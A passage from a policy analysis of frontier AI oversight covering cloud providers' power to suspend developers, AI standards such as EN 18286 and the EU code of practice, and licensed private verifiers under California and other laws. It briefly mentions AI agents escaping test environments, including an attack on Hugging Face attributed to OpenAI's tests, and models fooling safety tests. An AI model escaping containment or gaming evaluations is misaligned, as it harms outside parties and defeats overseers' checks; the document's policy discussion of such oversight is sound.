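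The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has met or will meet the Act's threshold for training compute, but it doesn't require the developer's cloud provider to confirm how much computing was used. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to make it easier for customers to switch to competitors, which may weaken a provider's hold over a developer that breaks the rules.

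### When providers have cut customers off

No cloud provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer over safety. Providers have suspended other important customers, though, and three cases show how such a decision can work.

| Provider and customer | Trigger | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, a social network, January 2021 | Posts encouraging violence around the attack on the US Capitol | 98 posts that Amazon had reported to Parler over several weeks | Parler went offline for about five weeks, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore service |
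| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, July 2025 | EU sanctions on Nayara | The sanctions list | Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored service within about a week |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians | Microsoft's business records, which supported parts of the reports | Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services but kept other contracts with the defence ministry |

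The Israeli case is the most useful for judging how a provider would detect a breach. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company had announced in May that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see everything its customers did. It ordered a new review after the August reports. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, without reading the unit's files, and found signs of heavy storage use in the Netherlands and use of AI services.

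Microsoft therefore had evidence in its own records but apparently understood it only after journalists told it what to look for. A cloud provider might similarly learn from the press or a regulator that a developer had broken a safety promise. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, more than six weeks before Microsoft acted. A frontier developer could copy its files in a similar way, but moving would be much harder because it would also need to find another 100,000 chips.

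A provider's power to cut off a customer depends heavily on their contract. Parler argued that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice to fix any breach, but the judge thought Parler was unlikely to win because the contract also let Amazon suspend service immediately. A developer that commits billions of dollars to a provider can negotiate better terms than Parler could. It might secure a long notice period, which would protect it from an arbitrary cut-off but make the threat of suspension less useful in an emergency.

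### Providers with a stake in the developer

If a developer owns its data centres, one division of the company would have to police another. Heim and colleagues recognize that this is a weak check, and suggest whistleblower protections and direct government inspections for such companies. Inspections would replace the intermediary with a regulator, so the state would lose the main advantage of using cloud providers, needing fewer inspectors of its own.

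An outside provider may have similar reasons to ignore a developer's problems. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission reported that some of these partnerships required developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. If Anthropic spends $111 billion with Google over ten years, it will pay an average of more than $900 million a month, and Google could lose that much for every month that a suspension stopped the payments. An accident caused by Anthropic would also harm Google, but other people would suffer most of the damage. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer with such close ties could collude on false reports.

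A provider that sells its own models has a motive to cut off a rival, and it could also learn a lot about that rival from the information that a verifier needs. Data on chips, power and network traffic might reveal how large the rival's next model will be and roughly when it will be ready. A provider could keep the staff who see this data apart from those who build its models, but outsiders would have to check that it did. Heim and colleagues suggest regulating the providers too, with spot checks, possible licences, and limits on the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

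Chip makers can also put pressure on cloud companies. Nvidia has told buyers that it won't sell chips to any company that rents more than half of its chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit. Nvidia linked this policy to the legal risk from the Remote Access Security Act. This suggests that a supplier may start checking its customers before a law requires it to. But Nvidia was responding to a bill with overwhelming support in the House, and no comparable bill creates a similar risk for companies that supply computing to a careless American developer.

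### Other countries and smaller training runs

A developer could avoid strict checks by moving to a country without them. Chinese companies did something similar for many years. They couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them in Southeast Asia, where imports of the chips soared, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Heim and colleagues propose common international standards, modelled on those for banks and money laundering, and suggest that access to advanced chips could depend on following them. Because the United States and its allies dominate the supply of these chips, this condition would be a strong reason to comply, but it would also encourage other countries to develop their own chips.

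Foreign customers also have reason to distrust these checks, because a government that can demand a cloud provider's records might use them to spy on competitors rather than to prevent accidents. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could report to the customer's home government, which would then share limited information with the US government.

Developers might also hide a large project by splitting it among several providers or disguising it. Either would usually make training slower and more expensive. Heim and colleagues point out that a new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten large providers for the next generation to stay below it at each one, and there may not be that many. The argument is weaker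 for a model only slightly above the threshold, which could be split between two providers. Providers would have to share information about customers to notice such a split, and competition law might restrict that.

The most serious long-term problem may be that developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. A regulator could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have to watch many more customers, most of them harmless.

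Cloud providers would keep some influence even then. The most capable models still tend to need the most computing, so new dangers will probably appear first in large training runs. Serving a model to millions of people also takes a lot of computing, even if training it took little. But someone could run a few copies of a stolen or freely available model without any provider noticing.

### The case against a private power to cut off

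A provider that cuts off a developer on its own suspicion both investigates the case and decides it, and the developer may lose its business before anyone independent has heard its side. If a provider shut off all of Anthropic's computing, every hospital, bank and software company that relied on Anthropic's models would also lose them, despite having done nothing wrong. A cut-off therefore belongs near the top of any scale of penalties.

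The rules can be unclear. After the American rule on remote access came out in November, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the position that renting such chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that many companies had thought it was lawful. The bureau itself had said in 2025 that it wouldn't enforce some related restrictions. A cautious provider facing this uncertainty will probably drop a customer rather than risk a penalty. The Nayara case raises a similar problem, since the EU imposed the sanctions, but the customer was in India and the provider was American.

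Officials may also be tempted to use private companies to do what the law doesn't let them do directly. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers and banks to stop dealing with the National Rifle Association because of its support for gun rights. The justices unanimously held that this would violate the right to free speech if true. A government that disliked a developer's politics could put similar pressure on the developer's cloud provider. The ruling would help the developer if it could prove that officials had punished its speech, but much less if they had cited safety.

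Supporters of cut-offs can reply that companies are generally free to choose their customers and that a court may be too slow when a model is already causing harm. That reply justifies a quick pause better than a permanent ban. Heim and colleagues recommend formal rules on when a developer loses access to computing at a given scale, official channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority between them. If anyone has the power to stop a training run, the developer should be able to appeal and have a chance to correct the problem. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes hosting companies give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal or prohibited content, though this requirement probably wouldn't cover a suspension over an unsafe training run.

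A fairer arrangement would have a public authority decide whether a developer's work is dangerous and the provider carry out that decision. In an emergency, the provider could pause a job for a few days, after which service would resume unless the authority confirmed the danger. The authority could also block access to new training clusters while leaving the developer's existing services running, so that hospitals and banks could keep using them. The law could protect a provider from lawsuits when it follows an official order but not when it acts for its own reasons. This arrangement requires an authority that can assess a frontier model within days. California took from July to November to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, so a pause of a few days would have expired long before the state had decided what to do.

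## Standards bodies: how a voluntary standard gains force

A cloud provider can't pause an unsafe test, and an insurer can't charge more for one, until someone defines a safe test. Standards bodies write such definitions but can't enforce them. Some of their standards still bind whole industries because governments, customers, insurers or courts attach consequences to them.

### From committee draft to certificate

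EN 18286 is the first standard that European committees finished for the EU's AI Act. It sets out how providers of AI systems should run a quality management system, the procedures, records and responsibilities through which a company controls its own work. Its publishers are two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafted it.

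The table's earlier dates come from *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith's blog post about the draft. The later dates come from *Artificial intelligence*, an iTeh Standards catalogue entry, and from Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation.

| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The European Commission requests standards for the AI Act | Commission |
| October 2024 | JTC 21 gets approval to start this one | National standards bodies |
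| October 2025 to January 2026 | Public enquiry on the draft | National standards bodies, after collecting comments |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal approval vote closes | National standards bodies |
| 12 July 2026 | Adoption, with publication soon after | CEN and CENELEC |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the EU's Official Journal | Commission |

CEN's members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. They send experts to the working groups that draft a standard, and later vote on the draft in a ballot that takes account of each country's population. Companies can't vote in that ballot, but their employees write much of the text and sit on the national committees that decide how each country votes. Groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can take part with EU funding, though they can't vote on the final text either.

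Employers generally pay for their experts' time and travel, which a large technology company can afford more easily than a charity. National bodies cover their costs partly through fees and partly by selling standards. For instance, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German edition of another AI Act draft from €173.40.

Once a standard exists, a company can hire a certification body to confirm that it meets the requirements. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. In January 2025, Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, from Schellman, an audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Auditors for such standards read a company's documents, interview staff and sample its records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The company pays for the certification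 and the audits.

### How others make a standard binding

American states and cities can adopt a private building code as law, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The International Code Council updates its model codes every three years. Anyone can propose a change, but public officials such as building inspectors and fire marshals cast the final votes. A legislature can then amend the code when adopting it. The council's 2009 code for houses required sprinklers in every new home, but most states removed that requirement after homebuilders objected to the cost. Only California and Maryland require sprinklers in new houses statewide.

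States usually adopt a particular edition of a standard, because a law that automatically accepted future editions would let a private body change the law. Builders can work with rules that are a few years old, but an AI standard that old might predate several generations of models and the attacks they can carry out.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law doesn't make developers adopt any of these, but a promise to follow one is as enforceable as the rest of the framework.

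A safe harbour gives a company protection from liability if it follows a standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to some companies that discover their own violation through an internal review, if they substantially follow guidance on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar framework. The larger the penalty it removes, the more such protection is worth. A developer wouldn't adopt an expensive standard just to avoid fines as small as SB 53's. It would have far more reason to do so if that protected it from lawsuits over a disaster, but victims would then have nobody to sue if the standard turned out to be too weak.

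Customers can require suppliers to meet a standard even when the law doesn't. No law required Anthropic to get its ISO certificate, and it most likely did so because business customers want reassurance about their suppliers. Insurers can also require a standard, as AIUC does with AIUC-1.

Courts also use standards as evidence of reasonable care, though following one doesn't guarantee that a company will win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies provided radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may raise a similar question about test environments. A detailed standard for containing AI agents would give the judge something to compare OpenAI's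 conduct with, though a lax one written by the industry would help OpenAI's defence.

### The AI Act's harmonised standards

The EU gives harmonised standards a stronger legal effect than a safe harbour in a single state. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a standard accurately reflects the AI Act before citing it in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, companies that follow it are presumed to comply. A company can ignore the standard, but then has to show by other means that it complies. Providers of some biometric systems must also use an outside assessor unless they fully apply the relevant standards, in which case they can assess themselves.

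EN 18286 covers only Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. A company that follows the standard gets no presumption that its system is accurate, secure or adequately supervised by people. Article 17 also applies only to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such.

It was still the only standard with this legal effect in late 2026. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. The draft on risk management was in public enquiry in Germany until 11 November. iTeh Standards lists a publication date of 30 March 2027 for the risk management standard (*AI Risk Management*) and 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN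 18282*).

CEN and CENELEC were due to finish by April 2025 but missed that deadline. The Commission then extended it to August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). A presentation from the Council of the EU gives the extended deadline as August 2026, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a second vote and leave the comments for the next version. They had also put unrelated AI proposals on hold, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness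 Newsletter* (2025). The measures saved time, but if a union found a serious flaw during an enquiry, CEN and CENELEC might publish the draft before correcting it.

Late standards helped to postpone the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It cites the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties a set time after the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most systems, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. That would have let private committees influence when the law took effect, and some of their members work for companies it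 would regulate. Fixed dates give those companies less to gain from slow work on the standards.

The new timetable could still be tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the risk management standard appears in March 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, companies will have about five months to adapt before the December deadline. If suitable standards don't arrive, the Commission can write its own common specifications, though it would then need to find the expertise it had hoped to get from the standards bodies.

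### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing. Developers of these models can instead follow a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of these models, while the chapter on safety and security is for the few, including frontier developers, whose models may pose systemic risks.

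Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's list of signatories to the code in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, so its refusal mainly changes how it shows that it complies.

A signatory can point to the code to show that it meets the Act's duties, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that hasn't signed must explain its own approach and can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. However, the European Union regulation that postponed the high-risk duties describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited" and confirms that they create no presumption of conformity.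 The Commission could therefore fine a signatory that followed the code if it concluded that the company had still broken the Act, though it would need to explain why a code it had endorsed as adequate was not enough.

### What the main documents demand

ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the code have different purposes. ISO wrote its standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI, including a small company with a customer service chatbot. The NIST framework, a voluntary American guide from 2023, is nearly as general. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models.

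| Document | One requirement | What it governs | Does it reach catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess and record how an AI system could affect people and societies | A process | Only if the company includes such risks in its assessment |
| NIST framework | Test a system regularly for safety, and show that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance | A measured result, against a limit the organisation chooses | In general terms; it advises stopping development where catastrophic risks are present |
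| EU code, safety chapter | Give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards, normally before release | A disclosure to the regulator | Yes, directly |

The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses another commitment in the chapter, which requires a developer to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. The people assigned must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could stop a developer from appointing a head of safety without resources, but a well-staffed safety team can still approve a dangerous model.

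Signatories must also define levels of risk, at least partly by what a model can do, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. This requirement comes closest to demanding a measured result, but each developer chooses its own cut-off. Similarly, DIN's *AI Risk Management* explains that the draft European standard on risk management makes providers set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A building code, by contrast, can require a wall to withstand a standard furnace test for two hours, whatever the builder thinks of the risk.

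The technical reason for the gap is that nobody can yet use test scores to predict a catastrophe. The political reason is that deciding how much risk the public should bear is awkward for a committee of volunteers, so the draft leaves that decision to the company that profits from the risk.

American standards work in 2026 has focused on testing methods. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models with developers' voluntary cooperation. In January, NIST published draft guidance on running automated tests of language models, and in February it announced an initiative on AI agent standards. Better methods would let insurers and regulators compare developers' results, but neither project sets a result at which a developer must stop. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how to assess and secure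 frontier models. These could become the "industry-consensus" practices that SB 53 mentions. However, the forum's members fund it, and it doesn't certify whether they follow its advice.

### Who writes the rules

Critics worry that companies will write standards to suit themselves. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's roughly 140 members worked for companies or consultancies. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* reports the complaint as saying that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open, though she can't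 force it to act (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Counting a working group's members doesn't prove that companies control the text, because the group seeks consensus and a consultant may argue for strict rules. The consumer group ANEC helped draft EN 18286 from the start and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But without names or minutes, an outsider can hardly tell whether ANEC's arguments changed the text.

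Older cases give the critics some support. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held an engineering society liable under competition law after committee members helped one manufacturer portray a rival's boiler safety device as dangerous. In 2019 the New York Times revealed an agreement that guaranteed homebuilders four of the 11 seats on two of the International Code Council's committees. Officials still had the final vote on the codes, but the builders could influence which proposals the committees endorsed before that vote.

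### Whether certificates improve safety

A company can have excellent procedures on paper and still sell a dangerous product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, although the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. The company hid the silicone before the auditors' announced visits. Similarly, an auditor who checked an AI developer's sound policy on isolating test environments, but not the environments themselves, could miss that engineers routinely made exceptions.

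Studies of environmental programmes suggest that outside checks matter. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme that then had no independent certification, reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported in 2005 that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside auditors, complied better with air pollution law than similar uncertified plants. Both studies had to adjust for companies choosing whether to join, so neither settles how much difference the programmes themselves made. The plants also had measurable legal limits to meet, unlike a certified AI developer.

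### Paying to read the law

A standard with legal effect is unusual because people may have to buy it to find out what it requires. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them outweighed those commercial interests.

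The ruling meant that the Commission couldn't refuse the request on commercial grounds, but it didn't abolish copyright in standards or make CEN and CENELEC publish everything free. By the same reasoning, a citizen should be able to see EN 18286, which the Commission has cited. That reasoning doesn't clearly extend to drafts, which have no legal effect yet, although people can influence a standard most at that stage. Many national bodies let people read drafts free online during the enquiry, which helps those who know that an enquiry is open.

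American courts have moved in a similar direction. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards online for free once governments had incorporated them into law, because its noncommercial copying was fair use. Standards bodies reply that sales fund their work and that without that income they would depend more on industry money or public grants. That is a difficulty, but charging the public is a poor solution when a small company or an injured person needs the text to know whether somebody broke the law. Governments that rely on a standard could pay the standards body to make it free.

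### The defence that developers know most

Developers have seen how their models fail, and they know which tests are practical. A committee that excluded them might demand a test that a model can easily fool or a safeguard that doesn't work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which illustrates how the expertise ends up in the companies. The report supports SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims, and it concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

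The defence justifies giving developers a large part in writing standards, but not the final vote. The building officials who vote on the International Code Council's rules depend on engineers and manufacturers for much of their technical knowledge, but they can still reject a proposal that mainly saves builders money. The EU also has some independent expertise. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, a panel of 60 independent scientists will support the AI Office's enforcement.

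Developers' advantage also varies by subject. They probably know far more than anyone else about how a new model behaves under unusual testing, so outsiders would struggle to write a good standard for that without them. But banks, armies and hospitals have isolated sensitive computer systems for decades, and their security engineers could write most of a standard for containing a test environment. They would need developers mainly to explain what an AI agent might try that a human intruder would not.

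## Licensed private verifiers and who pays them

A standard for safe testing does little unless someone competent checks whether developers follow it. Several governments would rather license or designate private bodies to do this, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), than hire their own inspectors. In most American schemes so far, the developer would choose and pay its verifier.

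### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed such a system in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that governments can't turn broad laws into technical requirements fast enough. Industry bodies can, but they don't answer to voters, and many decisions about AI concern values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster progress. They propose that elected governments decide what counts as safe enough and that private regulators compete to find the best ways of achieving it.

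1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for driverless cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires each company to buy regulation from a licensed firm, but the company chooses which one.
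4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, monitors the company and penalizes breaches. It might also build new tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions.
5. The government audits the private regulators and can revoke the licence of any that fail to achieve the outcome.

Suppose a government decides that AI agents being tested must not reach computers outside the test more than once in 100,000 runs, but leaves licensed private regulators to decide how developers should contain the agents. One regulator makes its customers disconnect every test from the internet. Another allows a connection but monitors it with software, and developers may prefer this because a connection makes the tests more realistic. If agents get out five times in every 100,000 runs among the second regulator's customers, that regulator has to tighten its rules or lose its licence.

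One verifier could hold licences in several countries, and governments could recognise each other's approvals. A developer might then need only one set of audits to satisfy California, Illinois and the EU.

The system works only if the government can measure the outcome. Officials can count fraudulent transactions, and escapes too if developers report them honestly. But nobody can show that a private regulator has kept the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic below one in 10,000. The government would have to use an earlier warning sign, such as how often a model helps a tester with a dangerous step in making a virus. Choosing that sign takes the technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark themselves argue governments lack. They acknowledge that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

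Private regulators would also be hard to compare if each had only one or two frontier developers as customers. If a regulator's only customer has several escapes, the regulator's rules may be weak, or the developer may be unusually careless.

### Ball's voluntary version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that government authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers meeting a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those certified would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for injury or damage) over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that later turned his idea into model legislation.

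He would certify the whole company, because developers update their models almost weekly and a rule about one model soon goes out of date. A company-wide check could cover training methods, security and models that only employees use. A private body could also pass safety information between competing developers, who might break competition law if they exchanged it directly.

The value of this bargain depends on how much a developer expects to lose in lawsuits. If it faces a 2 per cent chance each year of paying $5 billion for customers' misuse, full protection is worth $100 million a year, and a certificate that costs $60 million is worth buying. A developer that expects to win such lawsuits gains almost nothing from certification and can stay out. Developers therefore have the least reason to opt in when courts are lenient, which is also when the public has the least protection without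 certification.

Protection from lawsuits can also discourage safety measures that the certificate doesn't require. Suppose a $10 million filter would prevent $30 million a year in harm from misuse. A developer that has to pay for that harm will buy the filter, but a protected developer may not unless its certifier insists. Weil makes this objection, which resembles the problem with flat insurance premiums. But Ball's protection is narrower than general immunity. It covers claims over customers' misuse, so it would not have helped OpenAI after the July attack on Hugging Face, which resulted from the company's own tests.

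### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began close to Ball's proposal but ended up offering developers much less. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that certification would first have been a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. An amendment weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Lawmakers then removed the presumption too. Governor Newsom signed the revised bill on 9 September 2026, along with a companion law, AB 1405, although some articles from July 2026, including Weil's, describe SB 813 as having failed.

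Under the enacted SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate expert auditors as IVOs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of an earlier version, called them "effectively super-auditors". The law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court could probably have considered a sound audit anyway, so this adds little protection for the developer. An audit may even hurt the developer in court if it identified the fault that caused the harm and the developer ignored it.

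AB 1405 creates a wider registry for anyone who conducts a "covered" AI audit, meaning one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier definition in SB 813 covered audits of whether the AI system itself met minimum safety and reliability requirements. The final definition covers the company's procedures, so an auditor could approve a developer's procedure for reporting accidents without testing its models.

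The main rules, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces them, concern independence. An auditor can't check its own work or take an assignment if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. Nobody who held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months can take part. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining the developer for a year after an audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting a job there only while the audit is under way, so they can take one once it ends.

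The auditor must give the developer a detailed report that includes any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Neither law requires the auditor to send that report to the state. IVOs must send annual reports to the agency and legislature, but these cover the IVOs' methods, funding and governance, not their findings at each developer. IVOs can redact trade secrets and security information from these annual reports.

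Governor Newsom soon shortened the timetable. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gives separate dates for the two laws. Summaries have confused these dates. The order sets the registry deadline at 1 December 2027, but a law-firm article on Mondaq gives both that date and 1 May 2027.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the executive order |
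|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for becoming an IVO | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Neither the law nor the order sets a date for designating the first IVO. Newsom also leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could cancel the order, in which case only the later deadlines would remain.

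### Audit duties elsewhere

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to another analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Large developers now have to explain how they use outside assessors, but they can choose not to use any.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires an outside party to report each year on whether a large developer is following its own safety framework. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Those evaluations could find that a model is dangerous even if its developer followed its framework. Anthropic has backed the bill, while OpenAI has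 backed a narrower version. Both companies endorsed the two California laws, which require no audits.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set duties according to a developer's size. Only the largest frontier developers would have to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. The IVOs would report their findings to federal overseers, whereas the California laws do not send findings to the government. But a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply could fall outside the audit requirement.

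| Law or bill | Is verification compulsory? | What the verifier checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Risks of AI systems; controls needed to follow state law | **Enacted**; registry not yet open |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Companies that seek certification, through up to five approved IVOs | **Enacted** in spring 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Whether a large developer follows its own framework | **Enacted**, not yet in force |
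| Massachusetts Senate bill | Yes, every four months | The models themselves | **Proposed**, as of September |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for the largest developers | How the developer manages risk | **Proposed** |

According to Weil, Connecticut's certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability. That is a somewhat stronger benefit than California's wording offers ("relevant to, but not conclusive of"), so Connecticut's pilot may better test whether legal benefits persuade developers to seek certification.

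The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. Signatories can proceed without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from stopping a company, but it leaves some models without an outside check.

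### Why a paid verifier may be lenient

A verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to fail it. The threat of losing a licence can counteract this, but only if the verifier has enough other business to lose. Suppose a verifier has *n* customers that pay equal fees, and one of them deserves to fail. If the verifier fails it, that developer leaves, and the verifier keeps *n* − 1 fees. If the verifier passes it, the verifier keeps all *n* fees unless the state discovers the leniency and revokes its licence, which happens with probability *p*. Honesty pays better when

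*n* − 1 > (1 − *p*) × *n*

which simplifies to *p* > 1/*n*.

A verifier with 20 customers will be honest if the state would catch more than one lenient pass in 20. With two customers, the state has to catch more than half. A verifier with only one customer gains nothing by being honest, because losing that customer costs it as much as losing its licence. These figures leave out professional pride, lawsuits and reputation, but they show why frontier AI is a difficult market for verifiers. If several verifiers compete for a handful of developers, each will have few customers, which weakens the threat of losing a licence unless they also have plenty of work from smaller companies.

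Credit rating agencies are the usual warning against letting companies choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that had received that rating in 2006. Conflicts of interest were one cause, but the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

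Better evidence on competition comes from ordinary corporate debt. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became more generous and predicted defaults less well. But competition can also make standards stricter. Neil Doherty and colleagues reported in 2012 that when Standard & Poor's began rating American insurers in large numbers, it demanded more for a given grade than the established agency, A.M. Best. Strong insurers wanted the stricter rating because it distinguished them from weaker rivals.

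A frontier developer might seek a strict verifier for the same reason if its customers cared enough. Weil doubts that they do, because much of the danger from frontier AI falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. He therefore expects developers to look for lenient verifiers, so he would rather have insurers do the checking.

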